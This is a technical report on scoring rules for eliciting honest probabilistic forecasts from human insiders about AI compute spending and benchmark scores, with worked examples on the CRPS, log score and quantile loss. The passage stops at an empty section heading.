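# Eliciting continuous forecasts from insiders whose reports may be strategic

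## The forecasting task and the assumptions behind honest reporting

Forecast elicitation means asking people for numerical forecasts of a quantity before anyone knows its value. The elicitor is the person or body that asks and sets any payment for the answer. Often the best person to ask is an insider, someone whose job gives them information about the quantity, and often a stake in it or some power over it too. A finance manager at an AI company knows which data-centre contracts the company has signed, and a researcher there knows how an unreleased model did on last week's tests. Either could probably forecast more accurately than an outsider, but either may have reasons to report something other than what they think.

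AI forecasting often deals with two quantities of this sort: spending on computing power ("compute") and the best score any AI system has reached on a benchmark (a set of test problems). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a monthly survey of 339 experts, including key technical staff at leading AI companies. The median expert expected AI systems to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems that might each take a mathematics PhD student several days, and expected global private investment in AI to rise from $130bn in 2024 to $260bn a year by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, has since asked about other benchmarks and the capacity of the world's largest data centres.

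Regulators and the companies themselves also want such numbers. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for makers of the most advanced models, signatories estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached so far. They may give the estimate as a range of dates or as a probability distribution. In early 2026, the AI company Anthropic asked 16 of its staff whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could soon stand in for an entry-level researcher. It based its judgement of the model's research abilities mainly on their answers, according to *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. When a company relies this heavily on a few employees' answers, it matters whether they had any reason to shade them.

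### Belief, report and score

In this report's running example, an insider at an AI company thinks next year's compute spending is equally likely to fall anywhere from $40bn to $80bn. The elicitor accepts reports from $0 to $200bn. All calculations for this example come from the definitions, not from a published study.

The insider's belief is a cumulative distribution F, where F(x) is the probability they give to an outcome of x or less. Here F($40bn) is 0, F($50bn) is 25%, F($60bn) is 50%, and F($80bn) is 100%. Reading the curve from probabilities to outcomes gives its quantiles. A quantile is the value below which a stated share of the probability lies, so this insider's 25% quantile is $50bn and their 50% quantile, the median, is $60bn. Surveys often ask for a few quantiles because giving a whole curve is a lot of work. Murphy and colleagues ask for the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles on many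 of their questions. The typical expert put the 25% quantile for the share of US work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030 at 9%, which means they gave a 75% chance to a share of at least 9%.

What the insider actually states is the report, G. It may be a full distribution or a handful of quantiles, and nothing forces it to match F. (There may not even be a single F to match. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) points out that the classical theory deals only with forecasters whose belief takes the form of one exact probability distribution, and plenty of people asked about next year's budget will have something vaguer in mind.)

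A scoring rule takes the report, G, and the outcome, y, and returns a number. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004) treats that number as a reward, so higher is better. Most later work turns it into a loss, S(G, y), where lower is better, and losses are easier to follow in this setting. The insider receives a fixed fee minus k dollars for each unit of loss, where k = 1,000.

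Before the outcome is known the insider can only work with an average. Write S(G, F) for the loss that someone with belief F expects from reporting G. The scoring rule is strictly proper if

S(F, F) < S(G, F) for every report G that differs from F.

The expected loss is lowest only when the report equals the belief. The expected payment is the fee minus k × S(G, F), so the honest report also pays best on average. An insider who cares only about money therefore has a reason to report honestly.

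The choice of loss rule can determine whether an insider does best by reporting honestly. Suppose an insider believes there is a 25% chance that spending will exceed $70bn and is asked to report that probability, r. If the loss is the distance between r and the result, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, the expected loss is 0.25 × (1 − r) + 0.75 × r = 0.25 + 0.5r. This is lowest at r = 0, so the insider does best by claiming there is no chance at all. At $1,000 per unit of loss, reporting 0 instead of 25% saves the insider $125 on average. If the loss is the squared distance, the expected loss is 0.1875 + (r − 0.25)², which is lowest when the insider reports 25%. Reporting 10% instead would cost the insider $22.50 on average.

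The squared version is the Brier score, from 1950. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier with being the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", and McCarthy, in 1956, with the first clear statement of propriety in its modern sense. For quantities like spending, the continuous ranked probability score rewards honest reporting of a whole distribution, and the quantile score rewards honest reporting of stated quantiles. Both measure loss in the units of the quantity, so in the spending example one unit of loss is $1bn and costs the insider $1,000.

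The benchmark case differs in that the score runs from 0 to 100%, so reports must fall within that range and loss is measured in percentage points. It also differs in that the people who know most about next year's best score are trying to achieve it.

### What the guarantee rests on

Strict propriety is a mathematical fact about expected losses. To get from there to an actual employee telling the truth, the elicitor has to assume four more things:

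1. The insider values only the payment, and values it in proportion to its size.
2. The report changes neither the outcome nor any decision that the insider cares about.
3. The payment depends only on the insider's own report and the outcome.
4. The question will resolve, and the elicitor will pay, as agreed.

A risk-neutral person values money in proportion to its amount. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021) describes such a person as caring only about the expected value of the payoff, not its risk. Most people are not quite risk-neutral. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) gives a small example of how risk aversion can lead a forecaster to misreport under a proper scoring rule. Reporting 50% guarantees the same payment whatever happens, while the honest report pays more on average but makes the payment uncertain.

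The $70bn question works the same way. With a fee of $1,000 and the Brier score, a report of 50% pays $750 for certain. The honest 25% pays $937.50 if spending stays at or below $70bn and $437.50 if it doesn't, which averages $812.50. A cautious insider will be tempted to move towards 50%. If their satisfaction grows with the logarithm of the payment (a standard way to model caution) and they consider only this payment, their best report is about 34%. If they instead consider it alongside $100,000 of other wealth, their best report is 25.1%, too small a change for an elicitor to notice. People sometimes treat small gambles as if they had no other money, so the real distortion could fall anywhere between these figures. *Incentive-Compatible Elicitation of Quantiles* (2016) warns that, with risk aversion, proper rules for quantiles need not elicit the true ones either.

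One known fix is to adjust the payments so that the insider's satisfaction, rather than the dollar amount, follows the proper score. This requires knowing exactly how the insider values money, which the elicitor rarely does. Another, which *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) traces to several earlier papers, is to pay in lottery tickets, so that a better score gives a higher chance of winning one fixed prize. Because the insider either wins the prize or doesn't, anyone who wants it will prefer the highest chance of winning, whatever their attitude to risk.

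The other half of the assumption, that the insider values *only* the payment, is probably harder to satisfy. An outside stake is anything the insider gains or loses through the report or the outcome, apart from the score payment. Some outside stakes are harmless. Suppose the insider holds shares that rise when the company spends more on compute. If the report can't affect the spending or the share price, a risk-neutral insider expects the same gain from the shares whatever they report, so the shares don't influence the report. A risk-averse insider, though, could use the forecast as insurance, tilting it towards low spending so that the score pays well when the shares do badly.

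Stakes that depend on the report itself raise a different problem, which concerns the assumption about outcomes and decisions. The definition of S(G, F) treats the outcome as a draw from F whatever the insider reports, and it counts only the loss. If the finance committee sets the compute budget after reading the forecast, and the insider's team depends on that budget, then a higher report brings the insider a benefit that the scoring rule leaves out. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) studies this kind of adviser. An insider who signs the purchase orders could also report a narrow band around $60bn and then spend $60bn. Similarly, a researcher forecasting the benchmark result may be able to choose how many attempts the model gets. In both cases the forecast could be extremely accurate but give the elicitor little information about what would have happened otherwise.

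Strict propriety assumes that an insider's reward doesn't depend on anyone else's report. A prize for the best forecaster in the department violates this assumption because it also depends on what colleagues report, so using a proper score to pick the winner doesn't by itself guarantee that honest reporting is the insider's best strategy.

The last issue is resolution, the agreed procedure for fixing the true value once it is known. For compute spending, this procedure could easily change the answer by more than everything discussed above, depending on whether it counts leases, or data centres that a partner builds and the company rents. Murphy and colleagues took their investment figures from a published series. They note that it probably understates total AI investment and may not fully capture research inside companies, data-centre construction or investment by publicly traded companies.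 An expert forecasting "AI investment" in the ordinary sense would therefore be forecasting a much larger number than the one used to resolve the question.

Some doubts about being paid can also distort an insider's report. If the insider thinks there is a 20% chance that the elicitor never pays, regardless of spending, every report loses the same share of its expected payment, so honest reporting still maximizes that payment. But suppose the insider expects the company to cancel the exercise and pay no one in any year when spending falls below $50bn. The insider then earns nothing for outcomes below $50bn, whatever they report. Their best report is an even spread from $50bn to $80bn, which has a median of $65bn instead of the honest $60bn.

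### Three ways for a report to mislead

Suppose the insider gives a median of $75bn and the company then spends $60bn. The elicitor wants to know why the forecast was $15bn too high.

The insider may have believed all along that every value from $40bn to $80bn was equally likely, and said $75bn because a bigger forecast brings their team a bigger budget. A report is strategic when it differs from the insider's belief because the difference benefits them. Strictly proper scoring rules are designed to remove this motive, and they do so as long as the assumptions hold.

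The insider may instead have really expected $75bn. In that case the mistake is honest and G equals F, but F is inaccurate. No scoring rule can guarantee that F is accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives a likely example of such a mistake. In a survey that ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14%, rising to 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

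One miss is weak evidence, and a reader commenting on the results pointed out that the problem set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five solved. Still, the Institute had already found that experts underestimated progress on three other benchmarks, as did "superforecasters", people with strong records in general forecasting tournaments. When people with no obvious stake in the answer err in the same direction, strategy is a less likely explanation. A borderline case is someone whose career depends on large compute budgets and who may sincerely come to believe that such budgets are worthwhile. Their report still matches their belief, so a proper score will elicit it, and the error counts as an honest mistake.

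Finally, the insider may have answered a different question. They may have forecast the value of contracts signed during the year, while the resolution counts cash paid out. $75bn might have been an excellent forecast of contracts. This seems to have happened in Anthropic's survey, where five of the 16 staff at first gave an answer other than "unlikely". After following up with them, Anthropic wrote that they "had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold" or had grown more pessimistic on reflection. METR learned that one of the five never directly answered the intended question.

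Elicitors can make the same mistake when they interpret the answers. Murphy and colleagues asked their panel whether the average panelist would say, in 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. They then reported the result as a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the "rapid" scenario. But a panelist can think rapid progress is unlikely and still expect fellow panelists to describe progress as rapid. After readers objected, the Forecasting Research Institute revised both the report and its announcement.

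The score alone can't separate these cases, because the loss depends only on the report and the outcome. The insider who said $75bn receives the same penalty whether they were seeking a bigger budget, wrong about the world or thinking of contracts. Raising k increases the penalty for strategic reports and may also encourage more careful thought. *Prior knowledge elicitation* quotes a 1976 passage in which Matheson and Winkler listed such thought, alongside honesty, as something scoring rules should encourage. Raising k doesn't help when an insider has misread the question, since they already think they are giving the answer that will score best.

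## Scoring a full distribution over ordered outcomes

The chance that spending will exceed $70bn is only part of the insider's belief. To learn the whole belief, an elicitor can split the range into bins and ask for a probability for each. Suppose the bins are up to $50bn, $50bn to $60bn, $60bn to $70bn, and above $70bn. One of the insider's colleagues reports probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for these bins, and another reports 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4. The company then spends $75bn, which falls in the top bin.

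With several bins, the Brier score adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the result, counting the bin that occurred as 1 and the others as 0. The first colleague's loss is 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.3² + 0.6² = 0.50. The second colleague's loss contains the same four squares in a different order, so it is also 0.50. But the first colleague put the largest share of the remaining probability just below the right bin, while the second put it at the bottom of the range. Someone who ordered electricity for new data centres based on the second forecast would probably have ordered less and had a larger shortfall. The scores are the same because the Brier score depends only on how much probability went to each wrong bin, not on how far that bin was from the right one.

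The ranked probability score (RPS) accounts for the order of the bins by comparing cumulative probabilities. At each boundary between bins, it takes the reported probability that spending would be at or below that amount, subtracts 1 if it was and 0 if it wasn't, and squares the difference. The score is the sum of these squares.

| | Up to $50bn | Up to $60bn | Up to $70bn | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
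| First colleague | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.46 |
| Second colleague | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| What happened | 0 | 0 | 0 | |

Each boundary defines a yes-or-no question, such as "Will spending be $60bn or less?", and the RPS is the sum of the Brier scores on those questions. An honest probability gives the best expected score on each question, so an honest report gives the best expected total. No other report does as well, because the cumulative probabilities determine the probability of every bin.

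The RPS still ignores distances within a bin, so spending of $71bn and $199bn, which both fall in the top bin, produce the same loss. The elicitor can make the bins narrower and multiply the RPS by the bin width so that the loss doesn't grow just because there are more boundaries. For the insider in the running example, whose belief is spread evenly from $40bn to $80bn, the expected loss from honest reporting is 6.25 with $10bn bins, 6.56 with $5bn bins and 6.66 with $1bn bins. As the bins narrow, it approaches 6.67, the expected loss under the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS).

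### The continuous version

The CRPS replaces the sum over boundaries with an integral over every possible value x:

CRPS(G, y) = ∫(G(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

The term 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if the outcome is x or less, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the insider reports honestly and the company spends $70bn. Below $40bn and above $80bn, the report equals this term, so those ranges add nothing to the loss. Between $40bn and $70bn, the term is 0 while the report rises from 0 to 0.75, which adds 5.625. Between $70bn and $80bn, the term is 1 while the report rises from 0.75 to 1, which adds 0.208. The total loss is 5.83, so at $1,000 per unit the insider receives the fee minus about $5,830. The loss would be 3.33 if the company spent $60bn and 13.33 if it spent $80bn.

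Weather forecasters needed such scores early. Gneiting and Raftery credit Epstein, in 1969, and Staël von Holstein, in 1970, with rules that give a better score for probability placed closer to the outcome. Matheson and Winkler extended scoring rules from discrete to continuous distributions in 1976, in *Scoring Rules for Continuous Probability Distributions*, and most later papers cite them for the CRPS. (At least one cites Brown, from 1974, for the same formula.) The score was awkward to use for decades because few people knew how to evaluate the integral except by numerical approximation. Gneiting and Raftery, whose 2004 report became a much-cited 2007 article, drew attention to a form that is easier to compute:

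CRPS(G, y) = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|

Here X and X′ are two independent draws from the insider's reported distribution. The first term is the average distance from a draw to the outcome. The second is half the average distance between two draws, and subtracting it reduces the penalty for reporting uncertainty. For an outcome of $70bn, the terms are 12.5 and 6.67, so the score is again 5.83.

Without the second term, the insider would do best by hiding their uncertainty. The expected distance between an honest report and the outcome is 13.33, while the expected distance from a flat claim of "$60bn" is only 10, so the insider would name $60bn. The second term lowers the honest report's expected loss to 6.67. The $60bn claim's expected loss stays at 10, because two draws from it are always identical and it gets no deduction. For any single-number forecast, the CRPS is the absolute error, so the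 elicitor can compare a colleague who gives one figure with one who gives a full distribution.

### Why the honest report has the lowest expected loss

The proof takes one threshold at a time. Fix a value x, say $50bn. The insider believes that the outcome will be x or less with probability F(x), and reports G(x). Their expected squared gap at this threshold is

F(x)(1 − G(x))² + (1 − F(x))G(x)² = (G(x) − F(x))² + F(x)(1 − F(x)).

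Multiplying out both sides confirms that they are equal. Adding up over all thresholds gives

expected loss = ∫(G(x) − F(x))² dx + ∫F(x)(1 − F(x)) dx.

The insider's report appears only in the first integral, which is never negative and is zero exactly when G equals F. If two cumulative distributions differ at some point, they also differ over a short interval just to the right of it, which makes the integral positive. So the honest report has a lower expected loss than any other report.

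The second integral is the loss that even an honest insider expects, because they don't know the outcome. In the running example, F rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a $40bn range. The average value of F(1 − F) over that range is one sixth, so the expected loss is 40/6 = 6.67, or about $6,670. A better-informed insider who could narrow the range to $50bn–$70bn would expect to lose only 3.33. The score therefore rewards insiders for finding things out as well as for honesty, but a large loss may only mean that the question was hard.

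Reports with different faults can also have the same expected loss. "Equal scores do not imply equal quality," Nane and Cooke (2024) write in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, and their example fits the spending question once rescaled. If outcomes are spread evenly from $40bn to $80bn, a report that spreads its probability evenly over $40bn–$60bn has an expected loss of 10, and so does a report of exactly $60bn. The first forecaster has wrongly ruled out the top half of the range, while the second has the right median but is unjustifiably certain.

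The argument for strict propriety requires the second integral to be finite, which it is whenever the belief has a finite mean. Very heavy-tailed beliefs don't have one. Suppose an insider thinks the chance of spending more than any given amount halves each time the amount doubles, without limit. That belief has an infinite mean, so every report has an infinite expected loss, and an honest report no longer has a lower expected loss than any other. The elicitor in the running example avoids this problem by accepting reports only from $0 to $200bn. These limits also cap the loss at 200, so a fee of $200,000 would ensure that the insider never owes the elicitor money.

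The CRPS also needs a complete curve. When staff give only a few quantiles, somebody has to fill in the rest, and the score depends partly on how they do it. Scoring the quantiles directly avoids this. The two approaches are closely related, since the CRPS is (up to a constant factor) an average of quantile scores over all quantiles.

### Distance or density: the logarithmic score

The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which Good proposed in 1952. The loss is −log g(y), where g(y) is the report's probability density at the outcome y, measured per $1bn of spending, so a higher density means a lower loss. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, but it depends only on the density at the outcome, a property known as locality. In the four-bin example, both colleagues gave the top bin 0.4, so both have a logarithmic loss of 0.92.

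In the running example, the honest report has a density of 1/40 from $40bn to $80bn and zero elsewhere. The table compares its losses with those of a slightly hedged report, which keeps 99% of the probability in that range and spreads the other 1% evenly over the rest of the scale.

| Spending | CRPS, honest report | Log score, honest report | Log score, hedged report |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60bn | 3.3 | 3.69 | 3.70 |
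| $79bn | 12.4 | 3.69 | 3.70 |
| $81bn | 14.3 | infinite | 9.68 |
| $199bn | 132.3 | infinite | 9.68 |

Under the CRPS, spending of $81bn is hardly worse for the insider than $79bn, but $199bn is far worse. Under the logarithmic score, the loss becomes infinite above $80bn and is constant on either side of that point. No fee could cover an infinite loss, so an elicitor who uses this score has to set a minimum density or accept the risk that one careless zero will outweigh the rest of an insider's record.

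People have disagreed for decades about whether distance should matter. Gneiting and Raftery quote Bernardo, who argued in 1979 that only the probability a scientist gives to a small interval around the true value should count when others judge their conclusions. He also showed that, under mild conditions, the logarithmic score is essentially the only proper rule with this property. Ignoring distance seems reasonable for a scientific hypothesis but is harder to defend for a budget, since a company that planned for $80bn and spent $81bn has hardly any problem.

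The logarithmic score has an advantage when rare outcomes matter. Suppose the insider privately holds the hedged belief but leaves the 1% chance of a spending boom out of the report. The expected loss from this omission is infinite under the logarithmic score. Under the CRPS it is about $3 at $1,000 per unit, too little to make anyone think carefully about that chance.

The choice of scoring rule can change who looks like a good forecaster. Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, compared ten people who had all forecast the same 21 yes-or-no questions about world events. The correlation between their rankings under the Brier score and under the logarithmic score was only 0.15. One person came third under the Brier score and last under the logarithmic score, because they often gave extreme probabilities and were sometimes wrong. The group was small, and yes-or-no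 questions can't show how a rule treats distance between outcomes, so the result is little evidence about the CRPS. It still suggests that an elicitor should choose the rule before seeing whose ranking it helps. Among the large public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, according to Waghmare and Ziegel.

### Giving some outcomes more weight

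An elicitor who likes the CRPS but worries about a boom can give some thresholds more weight than others. The threshold-weighted CRPS is

∫w(x)(G(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where w(x) is a weight, never negative, that the elicitor fixes in advance. The proof of propriety works as before, since multiplying the Brier score at each threshold by a fixed number doesn't change the best answer. In the running example, a weight of 100 on every threshold above $80bn raises the average cost of leaving out the 1% from about $3 to about $226.

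Zero weights are riskier. If the elicitor cares only about spending above $70bn and gives everything below it a weight of zero, two reports that agree above $70bn always have the same loss, however much they differ below it. The insider then has no incentive either to lie or to tell the truth about the lower part of the range. A small positive weight fixes this. Meteorologists use threshold weighting to evaluate forecasts of dangerous weather. For example, *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) uses it to compare an AI weather model with a conventional one on heavy rain.

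The elicitor can't focus on booms by waiting to see what the company spends and then scoring only the forecasts for years when spending was high. This makes the weight depend on the outcome y instead of the threshold x, which Gneiting and Ranjan showed in 2011 makes any proper score improper. The insider's best report then has a density proportional to w(y)f(y), where w is the weight and f is the density of their belief. If the elicitor scores only outcomes above $70bn, the best report is an even spread from $70bn to $80bn, with a median of $75bn instead of the honest $60bn. For the same reason, an insider who expects no payment in years below $50bn does best with an even spread from $50bn to $80bn.

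*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) measured how badly this can go wrong by simulating 10,000 outcomes, each made up of a part that a skilled forecaster can predict and random noise. One forecaster knew the predictable part. A second knew only how outcomes vary overall. A third, the "extremist", knew the predictable part but always added 2.5 to it, even though only about 5% of outcomes exceed 1.64. The table shows their average losses.

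| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, only outcomes above 1.64 | Threshold-weighted CRPS, weight above 1.64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the predictable part | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Knows only the overall pattern | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

When Lerch and colleagues scored forecasts only on the extreme outcomes, the extremist had the best score of the three, but it came last by a wide margin when they used threshold weights. The extremist's advantage on extreme outcomes shrank when outcomes were highly predictable, because the skilled forecaster then predicted the extremes too.

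People often do this informally. After the 2008 financial crisis, newspapers celebrated the economists who had predicted it and seldom asked what else those economists had predicted. A reviewer at an AI company could do the same by picking the benchmarks where scores leapt last year and asking which researchers had forecast the leap. Some of those researchers may forecast leaps every year, and colleagues who notice them getting credit for it will learn to do so too.

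An elicitor who wants to pay only in high-spending years can instead ask, "If spending exceeds $70bn, how is it likely to be distributed?", and cancel the question if it doesn't. The even spread from $70bn to $80bn is then both the truthful answer and the best-paid one.

Threshold weights direct an insider's attention, but they may not help the elicitor identify who forecasts extremes best. In another of Lerch and colleagues' simulations, one forecast was exactly right and the other's tails were too fat. Statistical tests that used the ordinary logarithmic score picked out the right forecast about as reliably as tests that used weighted scores, and much more reliably for the far tail. Weighting discards information from ordinary outcomes, and an elicitor with only a handful of questions has little information to lose.

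### Dollars, doublings and percentage points

The loss so far has been in dollars, which may be the wrong scale for compute spending because it can double in a year. Suppose the insider gives a single forecast of $60bn. The loss is $60bn if spending turns out to be $120bn, but only $30bn if it turns out to be $30bn. An elicitor who considers these misses equally bad, because each is off by a factor of two, can measure spending in doublings (base-2 logarithms), which makes both losses equal to 1.

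Changing to a logarithmic scale keeps the score strictly proper. It is another kind of threshold weighting, with each threshold weighted by 1/x, because a $1bn step near $40bn covers twice as much of a doubling as a $1bn step near $80bn. The insider's honest report stays the same, but the penalties for errors at the top of the range shrink relative to those at the bottom. The honest report's expected loss is now 0.164 doublings, so the elicitor would have to reset k to about $41,000 per doubling to keep the expected deduction at $6,670.

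The better scale depends on what the forecast is for. If it will determine how much money the finance department sets aside, every dollar of error costs the same, so dollars make sense. If an outside researcher wants to know whether the growth of recent years will continue, measuring error in doublings suits the question better. Converting dollars to euros makes no real difference, because it multiplies every loss by the same number.

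The logarithmic score avoids this choice of scale. Measuring the outcome in doublings instead of dollars multiplies each report's density at the outcome by a factor that depends only on the outcome. Every report's loss therefore changes by the same amount, and the differences in loss between reports stay the same.

Benchmark scores have the opposite problem, because they bunch up at the top. Going from 98% to 99% halves the number of failures, yet it counts as one percentage point, the same as the much smaller improvement from 50% to 51%. An elicitor can stretch the top of the scale by using log odds, the logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate. On that scale, the step from 98% to 99% is about 18 times as long as the step from 50% to 51%. The bottom of the scale stretches in the same way, so the step from 1% to 2% is as long as the one from 98% to 99%.

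A perfect score of 100% is infinitely far away on a log-odds scale, which can make the CRPS infinite. Suppose a researcher spreads 70% of their probability evenly between 90% and 100%, and puts the remaining 30% on a perfect score. If the CRPS is computed in percentage points, the researcher loses 1.4 if the best score is 95% and 1.6 if it is 100%. If it is computed in log odds, the loss is infinite in both cases, because the report is off by a fixed amount over an infinite length of the scale. A logarithmic scale for spending has the same problem at $0. The simplest solution is to stop the scale at, say, 99% and count anything higher as 99%, provided the elicitor announces this beforehand and doesn't care about differences above that point. If they do care, they can ask for the probability of a perfect score as a separate yes-or-no question.

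The logarithmic score also has trouble with lumps of probability at single values. Gneiting and Raftery give the example of rainfall, which has a substantial chance of being exactly zero. A density can't represent a lump, but an insider can imitate one with a very narrow spike at 100%. If the outcome is then 100%, their loss can be made as low as they like by narrowing the spike. Giving 100% its own bin prevents this. Often the whole scale is already discrete. A benchmark with 15 problems, for example, has only 16 possible scores, so the elicitor needs only an RPS over those 16.

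### Comparing losses across questions

Scale matters most when an elicitor averages losses over several questions. In *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, Bolin and Wallin (2019) found that when one quantity has ten times the standard deviation of another, whoever predicts the more variable one better will probably win on average CRPS, even if they do much worse on the other. Suppose one insider forecasts a large company's spending as an even spread over a $40bn range, and another forecasts a small company's the same way over a $4bn range. Each puts the range an eighth of its width too high. The CRPS adds 0.60 to the first insider's expected loss and 0.06 to the second's. Someone with limited time to forecast both companies would sensibly spend nearly all of it on the large one.

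A common remedy is to divide each forecaster's loss by the loss of a reference forecast, such as "the same as last year". Bolin and Wallin note that the resulting "skill scores" are generally improper. The reference's loss depends on the outcome, so dividing by it gives extra weight to outcomes where the reference does well, and the insider gains by shifting their report towards those outcomes. Selecting forecasts after the event is a mistake for the same reason. Dividing by an amount fixed in advance, such as last year's actual spending, avoids this problem.

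Bolin and Wallin's own solution is the scaled CRPS. Written as a loss, it is

E|X − y| / E|X − X′| + ½ log E|X − X′|.

The first term measures the report's distance from the outcome relative to the report's own spread. On its own, it would encourage the insider to claim enormous uncertainty, so the second term penalizes a wide spread. The resulting score is proper and depends on relative errors. In the example of the two companies, it adds 0.045 to each insider's expected loss. The score still depends somewhat on scale, and Bolin and Wallin explain that a fully scale-independent score could not take a forecast's precision into account. A follow-up, *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023), applies the idea to extremes.

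The scaled version isn't always better. Bolin and Wallin point out that if the quantities are disease cases in different counties, removing the effect of scale gives each person in a small county more weight than each person in a large one. A regulator interested in total compute might likewise want the largest company to dominate the average. The formula is also undefined for anyone who names a single figure, since their spread is zero.

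Nane and Cooke instead replace the outcome with its position in the forecaster's distribution, v = G(y), and calculate the score as v² − v + 1/3. For the honest report and spending of $70bn, v is 0.75 and the score is 0.146. The score has no units, so an elicitor can combine scores from forecasts of dollars, percentages and dates. Nane and Cooke used it to analyse 6,761 past forecasts by experts from many fields. They designed it to test whether experts' stated probabilities match what happens, but say it doesn't detect underconfidence.

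That makes it unsuitable for paying insiders. The loss is lowest, at 0.083, when the outcome falls at the forecaster's median. An insider who expects an outcome between $40bn and $80bn could put half their probability below $40bn and half above $80bn. Every outcome in the range they expect would then count as their median, so they would get the lowest possible loss with a forecast that gives that range no probability. An honest report would have an expected loss of 0.167, twice as high.

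## Scoring quantiles and intervals

Few insiders would want to draw a complete curve for next year's spending, but most could name an amount that they think spending has a 10% chance of exceeding. That amount is their 90% quantile. It is $76bn for the insider in the running example, and the elicitor needs a payment rule that makes $76bn that insider's best answer.

Scores designed for probabilities give the wrong incentives when applied to quantiles, as Jose and Winkler (2009) showed in *Evaluating Quantile Assessments*. Suppose the elicitor applies the Brier score to the insider's answer as a claim that spending has a 90% chance of staying at or below the stated amount. The loss is 0.01 if spending is at or below that amount and 0.81 if it is above. The insider can name $200bn, the highest amount the elicitor accepts, and be sure of losing only 0.01.

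The quantile score, also known as pinball loss, avoids this by charging different rates for misses above and below the report. For a report q at level τ (0.9 for the 90% quantile) and an outcome y, the loss is

τ(y − q) if y is above q, and
(1 − τ)(q − y) if y is at or below q.

For a report of $76bn, the loss grows by 0.9 for every $1bn of spending above the report and by 0.1 for every $1bn below it. If the company spends $70bn, the loss is 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, or $600 at $1,000 per unit of loss. If it spends $80bn, the loss is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, or $3,600.

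To see why honesty pays, imagine the insider raising q slightly. If the outcome is above q, which has probability 1 − F(q), they save τ for each unit of the increase. Otherwise they lose an extra 1 − τ. The expected loss therefore changes at the rate

(1 − τ)F(q) − τ(1 − F(q)) = F(q) − τ.

As long as F(q) is below τ, a higher report lowers the expected loss. Once F(q) is above τ, a higher report raises it. The best report is the one where F(q) = τ, which is the definition of the quantile. In the running example the expected loss is 2.25 for a report of $70bn, 1.80 for the honest $76bn and 2.00 for $80bn. (Sometimes more than one value fits. An insider who sees an even chance of spending below $60bn or above $70bn, and no chance of anything between, has a median anywhere in that gap, and every value in it does equally well.)

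Jose and Winkler connect linear scores like this one to a practical decision problem, which compute planning illustrates. Suppose a company must reserve capacity before it knows how much it will need, and each $1bn of unmet need costs nine times as much as each $1bn of idle capacity. Reserving the 90% quantile of its need gives the lowest expected cost. An elicitor who knows roughly what each kind of error costs can use the ratio to choose which quantile to ask for.

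If the elicitor wants several quantiles, they can score each one and add up the scores. Each report affects only its own score, so the insider still does best by reporting every quantile honestly.

### What a single number means

At the 50% level the two rates are equal, so the quantile score is half the absolute error. Paying by absolute error therefore elicits the median. Other common payments elicit other numbers. The insider in the running example has a mean and median of $60bn, so a colleague with a lopsided belief illustrates this better. The colleague sees an even chance that the company will sign a large contract. Spending could be anywhere from $50bn to $60bn without the contract, or from $60bn to $120bn with it.

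| What determines the payment | Colleague's best single number |
|---|---|
| Absolute error | $60bn (the median) |
| Squared error | $72.5bn (the mean) |
| Error as a percentage of actual spending | $58.0bn |
| Error as a percentage of the forecast | $75.5bn |
| A fixed prize for landing within $5bn | $55bn |

Squared error elicits the mean because its expected value equals the variance of the belief, which the report can't change, plus the squared distance between the report and the mean. The prize elicits the centre of the most probable $10bn window, because a forecast wins if the outcome falls within $5bn of it. For the colleague, that window runs from $50bn to $60bn, so naming $55bn gives a 50% chance of winning, compared with 8% for naming the mean.

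Scoring by percentage error pushes forecasts down because a given dollar error counts for more when actual spending is low. Even the insider in the running example would lower their report from $60bn to $56.6bn. Companies often use percentage errors. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) cites three surveys published between 1995 and 2007 in which 44% to 52% of respondents used them.

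Gneiting also shows that a score that doesn't match the question can rank a constant forecast above a well-informed one. He simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset. A "statistician" always reported the true mean, a "pessimist" always said 0.05 and an "optimist" always said 5. The pessimist narrowly beat the statistician on absolute error and had about one eighteenth of the statistician's average percentage error. The optimist won when the score divided each error by the forecast. The statistician, who had the best information, won only on squared error, the only one of the four scores that elicits the mean.

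Gneiting advises telling forecasters the score in advance, or naming the summary they should report and using a score that fits it. If an elicitor asks staff only for their "best estimate" of compute spending, one may give a mean and another a median. In the colleague's case, these two answers would differ by $12.5bn, even if both people were honest and agreed about the facts.

### Dollars and log dollars

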